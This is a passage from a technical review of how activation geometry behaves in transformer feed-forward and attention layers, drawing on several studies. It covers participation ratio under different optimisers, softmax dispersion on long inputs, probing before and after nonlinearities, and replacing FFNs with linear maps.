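The near-perfect correlations across widths found in the GELU version of GPT-2 do not hold in these models either. In the longer AdamW runs, perplexity correlates with log width at −0.99, while log PR is almost unrelated to width. These two correlations put the correlation between log PR and perplexity between roughly −0.25 and 0.06, so post-activation PR would be nearly useless for ranking these eight models.

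AdamW alone cannot have caused this, because Jha and Reagen also used it for the GELU models, whose median PR grew with an exponent of about 0.89. The later models differ in activation function, normalisation, training text and learning-rate schedule, any of which could matter.

PR also did not follow the loss within a run. For rare tokens in the 8d model, post-activation PR rose from 278 at step 2,000 to 394 at step 4,000, then fell to 228 at step 8,000 and ended at 246. Jha and Reagen report that perplexity kept improving during these changes. Someone monitoring the run with post-activation PR would have seen a deterioration that did not appear in the loss.

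The width experiments report exponents only after the nonlinearity, so they show that post-activation geometry can differ at similar loss but do not test whether pre-activation geometry can too. If pre-activation PR also differed between AdamW and Dion at equal loss, its perfect ranking of the five optimisers would reflect which optimiser trained a model more than how well the model predicts.

### Frequent and rare tokens

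Jha and Reagen also divided the vocabulary into three groups that each account for about a third of the training text. The first contains only 30 very common tokens, the second 1,215, and the third the remaining 49,059. They computed separate post-activation spectra for each group and fitted the same power law to PR across the eight widths, with 6,000 training steps for every optimiser:

| Optimiser | 30 most common tokens | Next 1,215 | Remaining 49,059 |
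|---|---|---|---|
| NorMuon | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Muon | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Dion, rank 1/2 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Dion, rank 1/16 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| AdamW | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

For the rarest tokens, PR grows in proportion to width under Muon and NorMuon but much more slowly under AdamW. The difference in exponent between AdamW and Muon is largest for mid-frequency tokens, at 0.69, compared with 0.58 for rare tokens and 0.33 for common ones. The exponents for common tokens are the least reliable, with R² values between 0.43 and 0.75.

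The clearest pattern comes from varying Dion's rank fraction. As the fraction falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the exponent for rare tokens falls from 0.88 to 0.67, 0.48 and 0.40, and perplexity at the standard width rises from 28.28 to 28.79, 29.51 and 30.66. This comparison is more informative than one between unrelated optimisers because only one setting changes. It shows that limiting the number of directions per update affects both geometry and loss, but not that one causes the other.

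The exponents do not rank all the optimisers by performance. For rare tokens, Dion at rank 1/16 and AdamW have almost the same exponent (AdamW's has an uncertainty of ±0.31), but Dion has the lower perplexity at every width. In the 350-million-parameter models, Muon's exponent for rare tokens is 1.13 and NorMuon's is 0.88, although the model trained with NorMuon predicts slightly better.

Extra dimensions might help with rare tokens, since language models often struggle with uncommon facts, but the published perplexities cover all tokens together. Separate losses for the three groups would show whether the model better predicts the tokens whose PR grows most.

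### Why another study finds a rank of 2 to 4

Naganuma and colleagues report that post-activations typically have a stable rank of only 2 to 4, under both AdamW and Muon. This is far below the PR values of 547 and 864, mostly because stable rank and PR are defined differently. Their measurements also come from other models.

Stable rank is computed here without subtracting the mean, which keeps it low, as in the earlier centring example. As the number of independent neurons with standard normal pre-activations grows, stable rank approaches the mean of σ(z)² divided by the square of the mean of σ(z). This limit is π for ReLU and 6 for squared ReLU. With 4,096 of these squared-ReLU neurons, PR after centring is 4,096.

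The mean activation keeps stable rank low under any optimiser, so similar stable ranks under AdamW and Muon do not imply similar centred spectra. Gated FFNs may behave differently. Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that SwiGLU activations with random weights have a mean close to zero, which removes the large eigenvalue the mean would otherwise produce and lets stable rank grow with width.

### Does the geometry cause the lower loss?

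Each combination of optimiser and width has only one training run, so chance could affect the rankings. At 350 million parameters, the gap in loss between Muon and NorMuon is 0.007. In the much smaller models that Naganuma and colleagues trained, results varied by about ±0.004 to ±0.035 over three runs. The perplexity ranking is more secure than the small gap suggests, because NorMuon beat Muon at all eight widths in the smaller models and all four in the larger ones. The published ranking by PR before the nonlinearity has no such replication across widths.

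The width exponents may be noisier. Halving the number of attention heads, with the parameter count unchanged, raised the exponent for rare tokens from 1.02 to 1.39 under Muon and from 0.44 to 0.75 under AdamW. Muon's perplexity at the standard width barely changed, from 27.90 to 27.84. Either PR scaling can change a lot without affecting the loss, or single runs do not estimate the exponent reliably.

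AdamW may also have been at a disadvantage because Jha and Reagen trained without warm-up (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training) or gradient clipping (a limit on unusually large gradients). At 160 million parameters, AdamW was the only optimiser whose perplexity did not fall steadily with width, rising from 31.68 at 6d to 32.43 at 8d. Jha and Reagen tried three learning rates each for AdamW and Muon. AdamW's highest reliable exponent for rare tokens was 0.44 and Muon's lowest was 0.80, so the learning rate alone does not explain that gap.

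The models differ in more than the optimiser used for the weight matrices inside the blocks. In the Muon, NorMuon and Dion models, the sign-based optimiser Lion trained the token embeddings and the output layer, while AdamW trained all the parameters in its model. The choice of optimiser for these layers can greatly affect validation loss. Naganuma and colleagues kept Muon on the hidden matrices of a 31-million-parameter GPT-2 and reduced the loss from 5.68 to 4.92 by replacing sign-based updates with Muon-like ones for only the embeddings and output layer.

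Geometry could also influence which optimiser works, reversing the direction of cause and effect. Davis and Drusvyatskiy compared the guaranteed decrease in loss from a plain gradient step with that from a Muon-like step without momentum. For a weight matrix with gradient G and input activations A, the ratio is

(Muon-like decrease) / (gradient decrease) ≈ nr(G) / st(A)

Here st(A) is the uncentred stable rank of the inputs, and the nuclear rank nr(G) is the square of the sum of the gradient's singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. A low stable rank after the nonlinearity therefore favours Muon for W_down, the matrix that reads the post-activations. The argument does not cover AdamW, but it offers a reason why the same activations could suit one optimiser better than another.

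Davis and Drusvyatskiy quote an experiment by another group that fits this argument. In a 160-million-parameter model with plain FFNs, switching only W_down from Adam to Muon reduced the validation loss from 3.924 to 3.702, and switching all the attention and FFN matrices reduced it to 3.565. Switching W_down alone therefore gave 62% of the improvement, compared with 27% in a gated version of the model.

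This counts against the view that Muon helps mainly by spreading the pre-activations, because W_up produces them and W_down acts only afterwards. The change to W_down could still have affected the pre-activations indirectly, by changing the inputs to later layers and the gradients that reach W_up. Training with Muon on W_up alone, then on W_down alone, and measuring the pre- and post-activation spectra each time would show how closely the improvement follows pre-activation PR.

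A more direct test would keep AdamW but penalise concentrated pre-activation spectra during training. If PR rose to Muon's level and perplexity stayed the same, the high PR would be a by-product of Muon's updates, and comparing PR between optimisers would be a poor way to tell which model predicts better.

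## Attention scores before and after softmax on longer inputs

Each transformer block has a second nonlinearity, the softmax in its attention layer, and researchers can also record values before and after it. The evidence here concerns length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. When a model fails on longer inputs, the scores before softmax may still rank the relevant token first while the weights after it are too spread out to use. Alternatively, the scores themselves may be wrong.

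### Scores and weights

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. To update a token, a head computes a query vector q for it, along with a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ for every token it can read. The score of token i is the dot product

eᵢ = q · kᵢ

which standard transformers also divide by the square root of the vectors' length. Softmax turns the n scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

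αᵢ = exp(eᵢ/θ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ/θ)

The temperature θ is normally 1. Lowering it moves weight towards the highest scores, and in the limit of zero the top score receives all the weight. The head outputs the weighted average Σ αᵢ vᵢ.

Softmax acts across tokens, so each attention weight depends on all the scores, whereas the FFN's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A longer input adds terms to the softmax denominator, which can lower a token's weight even if its score stays the same.

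If one relevant token scores 4 above all the others, and the others score equally, its softmax weight among n tokens is e⁴/(e⁴ + n − 1). This weight falls from 0.78 among 16 tokens to 0.05 among 1,024, although the ranking and the margin stay the same. To keep a weight of 0.78 among 1,024 tokens, the margin would have to rise to 8.2.

The differences between scores can still be recovered after softmax, because ln(αᵢ/αⱼ) equals (eᵢ − eⱼ)/θ. The problem arises in the weighted average, where the 1,023 other tokens supply 95% of the output. As with the FFN, the nonlinearity mainly affects what the next linear step can extract.

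### Why the weights must spread out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dispersion eventually affects every token if the scores stay within fixed limits. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The numerator of αᵢ is then at most exp(δ/θ) times any term in the denominator, which has n terms, so

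αᵢ ≤ (1/n) exp(δ/θ)

In the example, δ is 4 and the limit for 1,024 tokens is 0.053, just above the actual weight.

A transformer's attention scores provably stay within fixed limits, however long the input, if the vocabulary is finite, the feed-forward layers are continuous, the temperature is fixed above zero, and the head attends to the whole input. Continuous layers keep a bounded set of vectors bounded. Attention outputs are weighted averages, so they cannot leave the range of the value vectors. Queries and keys are therefore bounded in every layer, and so are the scores computed from them.

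The theorem does not give the length at which a real model fails. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores averaged 5.7 across heads on about 4,000 tokens of code, and the largest difference was 14.8. If these differences stayed the same at every length, all weights would be below 0.05 by about 5,900 tokens in a head with the average difference, and by about 52 million tokens in the head with the largest difference. Weights usually fall sooner than the bound requires, because most competing tokens score above the minimum.

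A small attention weight on the relevant token does not immediately cause an error. Veličković and colleagues proved that errors must eventually occur, but their proof relies on rounding, which removes the token's contribution once its weight is small enough. Until then, later layers may still detect that contribution if the average of the other tokens is predictable.

### Finding the maximum in longer lists

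To test the effect, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. The table gives its average accuracy over ten training runs, with the usual softmax and with a remedy they call adaptive temperature:

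| Items | Usual softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the network had lost almost all of its ability at the largest size.

Adaptive temperature computes the entropy of the attention weights and lowers the temperature θ when the entropy is high. It does not change the trained parameters or the order of the scores. The extra correct answers must therefore come from information already in the scores.

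However, the remedy recovers only 3.9 of the 44.8 percentage points lost between 16 and 1,024 items. The scores may contain little more useful information, or the rule may use them poorly. The second explanation is plausible because the rule was fitted only on examples in which the correct item did not have the highest score. The other examples were left out because their best temperature is zero. The rule therefore sets the temperature too high when the correct item does have the highest score.

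Larger sets also require more precise scores. The average gap between the two highest priorities is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00024 for 4,096. In this task, unlike the worked example where the margin stays at 4, larger sets worsen both dispersion and the effect of imprecise scores.

### Separating diffuse weights from wrong scores

Setting the temperature to zero separates the two causes, because the output then depends only on which item has the highest score. Veličković and colleagues expected this to reduce accuracy, since the wrong item can come first. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, tried it on a replication of their network and on two other kinds of network:

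| Network and test | As trained | At zero temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network, maximum of 4,096 items | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| Network with built-in comparisons, maximum of 4,096 items | 42% | at least 99.96% |
| Card-game network, 364 cards | 72.0% | 99.8% |

Setting the temperature to zero doubled the softmax network's accuracy, so dispersion caused some of the errors. But the network still gave the wrong answer for 63.7% of sets, which means a wrong item had the highest score in at least that many.

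Mohsenvand traced these errors to small offsets in the scores. Within a class, the score rose with priority, but each class had its own fixed offset, equivalent to a difference in priority of 0.002 to 0.006 across the trained networks. These offsets hardly matter among 16 items, where the top two priorities are typically 0.059 apart. Among 4,096 items, the offsets are roughly 8 to 25 times the typical gap between the top two, so the network often ranks items by class instead of priority. The offsets alone predicted each network's zero-temperature accuracy at this size to within 0.5 points.

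The second network compares priorities directly, so it has no learned offsets. During training, it used a soft count of how many competing items outranked each one. At zero temperature the same weights were almost perfect, so in this network the scores were right and the soft count caused nearly all the errors.

The third test uses the card game SET, in which certain triples of cards form a set. Given one card, the network must decide whether any two cards on the table complete a set with it, which requires scoring pairs of cards. Mohsenvand trained six networks on tables of 8 cards, which have 28 pairs, and tested them on tables of 364 cards, which have 66,066. Multiplying the scores by 2, 4 and 8 raised average accuracy from 72.0% to 83.1%, 98.7% and 99.7%, respectively. This improvement is expected if the scores rank the pairs correctly and the errors come from dispersion.

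All three kinds of network fail on larger inputs, and their ordinary accuracy does not show why. The exact split between causes of error in the softmax network is uncertain, because the replication scored up to 18.5 points lower than the original at some sizes. The evidence for wrong attention scores is still strong, since the measured offsets predict the errors that remain at zero temperature.

### Rescaled softmax in language models

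In the worked example, the margin needed for a given weight grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, n. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, therefore multiplied the scores by s log n, where each head learns its own s. If the top score leads the next one by more than 1/s before scaling, its weight approaches 1 as n grows. In the example, a multiplier set to 1 at 16 tokens is 2.5 at 1,024 tokens, where it raises the margin from 4 to 10 and the weight from 0.05 to 0.96.

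Nakanishi also let a model learn a separate multiplier for every context length, and the learned values closely fit a logarithmic function of that length. A 162-million-parameter model trained with the new function on 1,024 tokens could retrieve a seven-digit number from contexts about ten times as long. The standard model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, even its best head put almost no attention weight on the number.

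Replacing softmax in the standard model after training substantially improved retrieval, which suggests that the model's attention scores contained information that softmax had made hard to use. The modified model still performed much worse than the model trained with the new function from the start. However, rescaling scores during training also changes which scores a model learns, so the success of the model trained that way is not evidence of what the standard model's scores contained.

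Dispersion may not account for the whole difference in this comparison. Before testing, Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary positional encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining, which made the standard model worse even on short contexts.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, tested logarithmic scaling against entmax, which gives tokens with low scores a weight of exactly zero. They trained models with 420 million parameters on 2,048 tokens and measured how often each retrieved a fact hidden in a longer text:

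| Attention function | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Softmax with log n scaling | 99.8% | 92.0% | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 99.8% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.4% |

Removing low-scoring tokens barely helped at the longest length unless the model also rescaled the scores with length. In a harder version of the test, the best method reached only 25.4% at 8,192 tokens.

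The smaller experiments show that the diagnosis depends on the task. In models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, ordinary softmax still reached 80.2% accuracy at 16,384 tokens when the task was looking up stored values. When the task was reversing or sorting a sequence, accuracy fell to zero at 128 tokens, both with ordinary softmax and with log n scaling. Dispersion alone probably did not cause such an early failure, since doubling the number of similar competitors can at most roughly halve a token's weight. The scores might depend too closely on the positions seen in training. An output on these tasks also counts as correct only if every position is right, which magnifies the effect of small errors.

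Entmax with learned scaling solved both tasks almost perfectly at 128 tokens, so the attention function matters. However, as in the comparison of GELU and ReLU, each model learned its own weights, so the results do not show whether the improvement came from better scores or from the function applied to them. Half of the heads also used ALiBi, a positional method that subtracts a penalty proportional to distance. Scores in those heads have no lower limit, so the dispersion theorem does not apply to them.

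### Limits of sharpening

More recent work generally supports rescaling attention scores with input length but differs on how much is needed. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) reports that multiplying all scores by 1.5 improved retrieval from long texts in a model that combines two kinds of attention, and that a factor growing with the logarithm of position worked better. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simplified model of attention, the critical scaling rate is log n, where n is the input length. With less scaling, all tokens collapse towards one direction, and with more, each token attends only to itself.

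Hayase and Karakida (2026) argue in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the best rate for increasing the score multiplier with input length n depends on how many competitors score close to the top. Their theory explains why earlier analyses arrived at rates from (log n)^(1/2) to (log n)². In the maximum task, the gap between the two highest priorities shrinks roughly as 1/n, so if scores are proportional to priority, the multiplier would have to grow in proportion to n, and scaling by log n would be far too weak.

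Sharpening can also make a model worse. *SSA* (2025) describes a failure in which softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token with a very high score, whether or not it is relevant. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) derives a best temperature above zero for competing tokens with correlated scores. At lower temperatures, more of the weight goes to the highest-scoring competitor, so the relevant token needs a stronger signal.

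*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) attributes the problem to the scores. It proves that, in the worst case, the relevant token's margin must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the context length, and argues that a remedy applied after training must change the products of queries and keys. But Nakanishi's method also changes these products, since multiplying the scores by s log n is the same as multiplying the query by s log n. Whether a margin is too small or a temperature too high is therefore partly a matter of definition. The ranking of tokens by score is a clearer test, because changing the query's direction can correct a wrong ranking but changing the temperature cannot.

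*SharpDraft* (2026) separates the number of tokens from changes in the contrast between the top scores and the rest. It studies long outputs in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. Most of the retrieval experiments do not make this separation. Nakanishi, for example, measured the weight on the hidden number but not the rank of its score. Recording that rank in the standard model's heads as the context grows would show whether they still score the number above other tokens before softmax.

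## Reading known variables before and after the feed-forward network

PR and the other spectral measures describe how activations spread out, not what they contain. If a researcher knows the value of a variable, such as position on a map, for every token, they can test more directly how well a linear function of the activations, called a linear probe, recovers it. They fit the probe on some examples and score it on others, using accuracy if the variable is a class and otherwise R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe predicts.

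Researchers have used probes to compare the pre-activation z with the post-activation a, and to compare the residual stream just after attention with the residual stream after the FFN adds its output. The second comparison spans W_up, σ and W_down, so a change in probe score can't be attributed to the nonlinearity alone.

### What a probe can gain or lose at the nonlinearity

The pre-activation z is a linear function of the FFN's input x. If W_up has full rank, a linear probe can read the same variables from z as from x, so any difference between the two probes' results comes from how they were fitted.

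The nonlinearity makes some variables easier to read and others harder. In the earlier example where one variable g feeds neurons with weights of +1 and −1, ReLU leaves g perfectly readable and raises the R² for |g| from 0 to 1. If all the weights are +1, the R² for g falls from 1 to 0.73 and the R² for |g| rises only to 0.27. PR stays at 1 in this second layer even though the probe loses about a quarter of the variance of g, and it rises in the layer with mixed weights, where the probe loses none.

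### GELU in GPT-2

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) needed to know whether two groups of tokens that a flat boundary separates in the residual stream remain separable after GELU, and they examined this in GPT-2 Small in an appendix.

They began with the geometry of the activations. From each of 1,000 web texts they drew 250 sets of four different tokens, i, j, k and l, and computed

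(zᵢ − zⱼ) · (zₖ − zₗ)

This product is large when the step from token j to token i points the same way as the step from l to k. A straight-line fit between this product and the same product computed from the activations after GELU had an r² of about 0.8 or higher in every layer except the first.

The result is limited in two ways. The products compare the directions of differences between tokens, not distances, which would require using the same pair twice. The "after" vector was also only the part of the post-activation that lies in the kernel of W_down, the set of directions that W_down maps to zero.

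Makelov and colleagues also proved that any two linearly separable groups stay separable if the nonlinearity multiplies every product by the same positive number λ. They write the boundary with the widest margin as a weighted sum of differences between examples. Its gap between the groups is then a sum of these products, so the nonlinearity multiplies the gap by λ.

GELU does not meet this condition exactly, since an r² of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained. The proof also uses products in which the two pairs share a token, and the regression data did not include those. The lemma therefore makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that separability is preserved in GPT-2.

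In a direct test that supports this, Makelov and colleagues fitted probes on the full post-activation to recover the residual stream's component along random directions. The average R² on held-out data was 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.17. They had only 2,000 activation vectors for a probe with 3,072 inputs, so more data might raise the score. They did not report the same probe on the pre-activations, and LayerNorm had already removed the length of each token's vector, so GELU may not account for all of the unexplained variance.

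For a binary variable, they shifted each residual vector forwards or backwards along a random direction and trained a classifier on the post-activations to tell which way it had moved. Accuracy was 99.6% when the shift was a tenth of the vector's typical length, 87% at a hundredth and 69% at a ten-thousandth, compared with 50% for guessing. Natural variables are probably harder to read, because the shift in this test was the same size for every token.

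### Why PR can change while a variable stays readable

PR rises across GELU in trained GPT-2 models, but much of the linear structure remains. Both can happen because GELU can add many weak directions without disturbing the strong ones.

Suppose the pre-activations vary equally in 10 directions with a variance of 1 each, so PR is 10. The nonlinearity copies these directions and adds 1,000 uncorrelated ones with a variance of 0.02 each. PR becomes

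(10 + 20)² / (10 + 0.4) = 87

A probe can still read all of the original 10 directions perfectly, and the products that Makelov and colleagues measured would barely change. The variance of these products is proportional to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The new directions contribute only 0.4 of the total of 10.4, so the r² would be 0.96.

In the random layer from the earlier estimates, GELU raises the PR from about 615 to 993. Each neuron's output is only 72% linear, but the layer has four neurons for every input dimension, so a probe can average out much of the nonlinear part. With unlimited data, the probe would recover any direction of x with an R² of about 0.89.

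A single neuron is less reliable than a probe that combines thousands of them. GELU falls slightly as its input rises from very negative values to about −0.75, so the token with the higher pre-activation on a neuron can have the lower post-activation. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), 60 to 62% of the pre-activations in a trained model lay in this range across three training runs. GELU's output there stays between −0.17 and 0, which limits the effect of any change in order.

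### Readable variables that W_down ignores

In GPT-2 Small, W_down maps 3,072 entries to 768, so its kernel has at least 2,304 dimensions. Variation within the kernel never reaches the residual stream, but it still contributes to post-activation PR, and a probe on the post-activations can still use it.

Another experiment by Makelov and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name, so the other name is the natural continuation. They searched one FFN's post-activations for a set of 100 directions whose values, when swapped between sentences, would change which name the model predicted. The best set reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 62%.

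They then split each direction into the part inside the kernel of W_down and the part outside it, and swapped each part separately. The reduction shrank to 17%. Most of the original effect had come from mixing a readable direction that W_down maps to zero with one that is normally inactive. When they gave the FFN random weights, a similar search still found a direction that worked. A variable's presence in the post-activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it there.

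### Class labels in larger models

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted more than 144,000 probes at eight points in each block, including the pre-activation and post-activation. They probed 15 image models on 18 classification datasets and nine language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text tasks.

For the image models, the post-activation gave the highest accuracy in 64.8% of the 270 model-dataset combinations. No other point, including the pre-activation, was best in more than 9.3%. For eight of the nine language models, the normalised input to the FFN was the best point. Reading it at 60% of the model's depth raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points over reading the final residual stream, the usual choice.

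The post-activation may have an advantage in image models partly because Odonnat and colleagues averaged each vector over all the patches of an image before fitting the probe. The average of z is just W_up times the average input, but the average of a also carries information about how each neuron varies between patches. For example, a neuron with pre-activations of −1 and 1 on two patches has the same average as one with 0 and 0, but after ReLU the averages are 0.5 and 0. A probe applied to single patches or tokens would not have this extra information.

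### Belief states after attention and after the FFN

The best internal representation for natural text is rarely known. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies small transformers trained on an artificial process for which the optimal prediction is known. The process has three hidden states and three tokens, one for each state. At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and the state it is then in produces its own token with probability α.

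An optimal predictor tracks its belief state, the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief state after every token by multiplying the old probabilities by the new evidence and rescaling them to sum to 1. A single attention layer can't perform this update because it processes the earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions.

Piotrowski and colleagues derived the closest additive version of Bayes' rule. It starts from equal probabilities and adds one correction for each token, which is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every later step. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, both methods give the first state a probability of 60% after one of its tokens. After ten in a row, the additive version gives 92% and Bayes' rule gives 82%.

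Their models had one layer, with d = 64 and D = 256, and each trained on about 15 million tokens. They recorded the residual stream for every possible sequence of up to ten tokens and plotted its main directions of variation. After attention, the points formed the pattern that the additive rule predicts, most closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6. The FFN then transformed this pattern into that of the optimal belief states, using only the information at each position. The evidence is a visual match between the plots, with no probe score.

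This correction had no consistent effect on dimension. The PR values below are calculated from the shares of variance that Piotrowski and colleagues published:

| x | α | PR after attention | PR after the FFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

PR rose in two cases and fell in two, although the FFN did the same job in all four. The change in PR depends on the shape of the optimal belief states, which differs between processes.

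The geometry after the FFN was also correlated with prediction quality. When x is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. One attention head cannot produce this alternation because its weights are never negative. In this range, models with one head had a distorted final geometry and predicted worse, and adding a second head fixed both. The limitation was in attention, but it was visible after the FFN as a departure from the optimal pattern.

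### Positions on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses probe scores to make a similar comparison. Its transformers predict the next move of a random walker that takes 20 steps on a square grid. Depending on the variant, the walker must return to its starting point, end at one of two points, or return to the start while avoiding four obstacles. The models receive up to eight moves as input.

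The walker's position and the number of steps taken determine the probabilities of all its future moves. The known variables are therefore the average horizontal and vertical displacement per step and the logarithm of the time. The study trained 12 architectures with one or two layers on each variant. The table gives the range of R² between these variables and the residual stream:

| Variant | After attention | After the FFN |
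|---|---|---|
| Return to start | 0.93–0.99 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Two possible endpoints | 0.96–0.99 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Obstacles | 0.84–0.97 | 0.08–0.75 |

Attention produces these coordinates by giving roughly equal weight to all the moves so far, since the average of the moves is the displacement per step. The FFN then turns the coordinates into next-move probabilities, which depend on the variant.

Position may be no harder to read after the FFN, even though the scores are lower there. The paper says the score measures how well the coordinates can be recovered from the activations, but its methods suggest that the fit predicted the activations from the coordinates. The two scores can differ greatly. If 3 of 100 equally strong directions hold the coordinates exactly and the rest hold something else, a probe recovers the coordinates with an R² of 1, but the coordinates explain only 3% of the variance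 in the activations. If the fit did predict the activations, the lower scores mean that the FFN mainly adds variation that is not linear in position.

Models trained on different variants also had similar activations after attention but different ones after the FFN. The study measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry up to rotation and scale. For most pairs of variants, CKA was 0.95 to 0.97 after attention. Between the return-to-start models and the one-layer obstacle models, it fell from 0.82 after attention to 0.43 after the FFN.

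A measurement after attention would therefore miss much of the difference between models that make different predictions. The probabilities of the next move are almost perfectly readable after the FFN, but this is nearly inevitable because the model's output is a linear function of the final normalised activations.

Neither R² tracks how well these models predict. All of them reached the lowest possible loss, including those with an R² below 0.11 after the FFN. Good prediction also does not require a layer devoted mostly to position. The study trained 60 recurrent networks, which read the moves one at a time, and most reached almost the same loss, although the coordinates explained only 48 to 79% of the variance in the networks' hidden states.

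### Replacing the FFN with a linear map

Probes measure what a linear map could read, but not whether the model needs the nonlinearity. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested this by replacing one FFN at a time with the linear map that best reproduces its output, fitted on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table gives the increase in perplexity for the cheapest and most expensive of the layers tested:

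| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia (162 million) | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia (405 million) | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia (1 billion) | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 1.9% | 513.2% |

In the largest Pythia model, only the first layer's nonlinearity was critical. Removing the nonlinearity from any one of layers 7 to 15 degraded performance by less than 4%. GPT-2 Large had no critical layer.

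The replacement also affected tokens unevenly. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, it raised the loss by a median of only 0.003, but by at least 0.45 for the worst-affected 5% of tokens. A word's average increase in loss in one set of Wikipedia articles had almost no correlation with its average increase in another (0.04), so the large increases were not tied to particular words. A spectrum computed over all tokens could easily miss a nonlinear effect that matters for only 5% of them.

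Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured how much of each FFN's output a linear map explains in three small models with the same depth and d. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, while the LLaMA-style model has a gated FFN:

| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia | LLaMA-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
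| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia have the same activation function but very different profiles, so how nonlinear an FFN is in practice depends on its learned weights. The profiles barely changed when Whipp used a novel or a book of puzzles instead of Wikipedia.

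Replacing an FFN with a linear map can raise perplexity sharply even when the map's R² is high. In the LLaMA-style model, a linear map explained 96% of the variance in the first FFN's output, but replacing the FFN with it raised perplexity from about 41 to 117. In GPT-2's first layer, where the R² was lower, perplexity rose by only 2.6 from about 64. One reason is that R², like PR, depends mostly on the directions with the most variance. In GPT-2's third layer, the overall R² is 0.996, but the R² for the median entry of the output vector is 0.16, because a single direction has almost all the variance.

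A small rise in perplexity when a linear map replaces an FFN doesn't prove that the FFN is nearly linear either, because the FFN may contribute little to the residual stream. Replacing the FFN's output with its average would test this. If that raised perplexity about as much as the linear map did, neither the FFN nor the linear map would be contributing much.

Balogh goes further and argues that some nonlinear FFNs were harmful. After four middle FFNs of GPT-2 Medium were replaced with linear maps, further training on Wikipedia text lowered perplexity by 13.5% relative to the original model. But the same amount of training without any replacement lowered it by 14.8%. A version that learned to mix the linear and nonlinear outputs lowered it by 17.3%, which suggests that these layers can work with less nonlinearity, but not that removing it entirely improves them. Whipp found the same problem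 with judging replacements after further training. In the second layer of GPT-2, training the linear replacement lowered perplexity by 6.9, while training the original FFN in the same way lowered it by 20.7.

These results also suggest testing the reinjection ratio by measuring, in the same model, each layer's PR gain and the performance lost when that layer is replaced. If a large rise in dimension marks a layer whose nonlinearity matters, replacing the layers with the highest PR gain should reduce performance the most.

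## Language-model checkpoints with stable loss and unstable generalisation

Most of the correlations so far use held-out loss as the measure of generalisation. But two checkpoints of a language model can have nearly the same loss and still behave very differently when a shallow pattern suggests the wrong answer. An activation metric that revealed this difference would add information that the loss lacks. The evidence that activation rank reveals it is weak, and none of that evidence compares activations before and after the FFN's nonlinearity.

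### Tests with a tempting wrong answer

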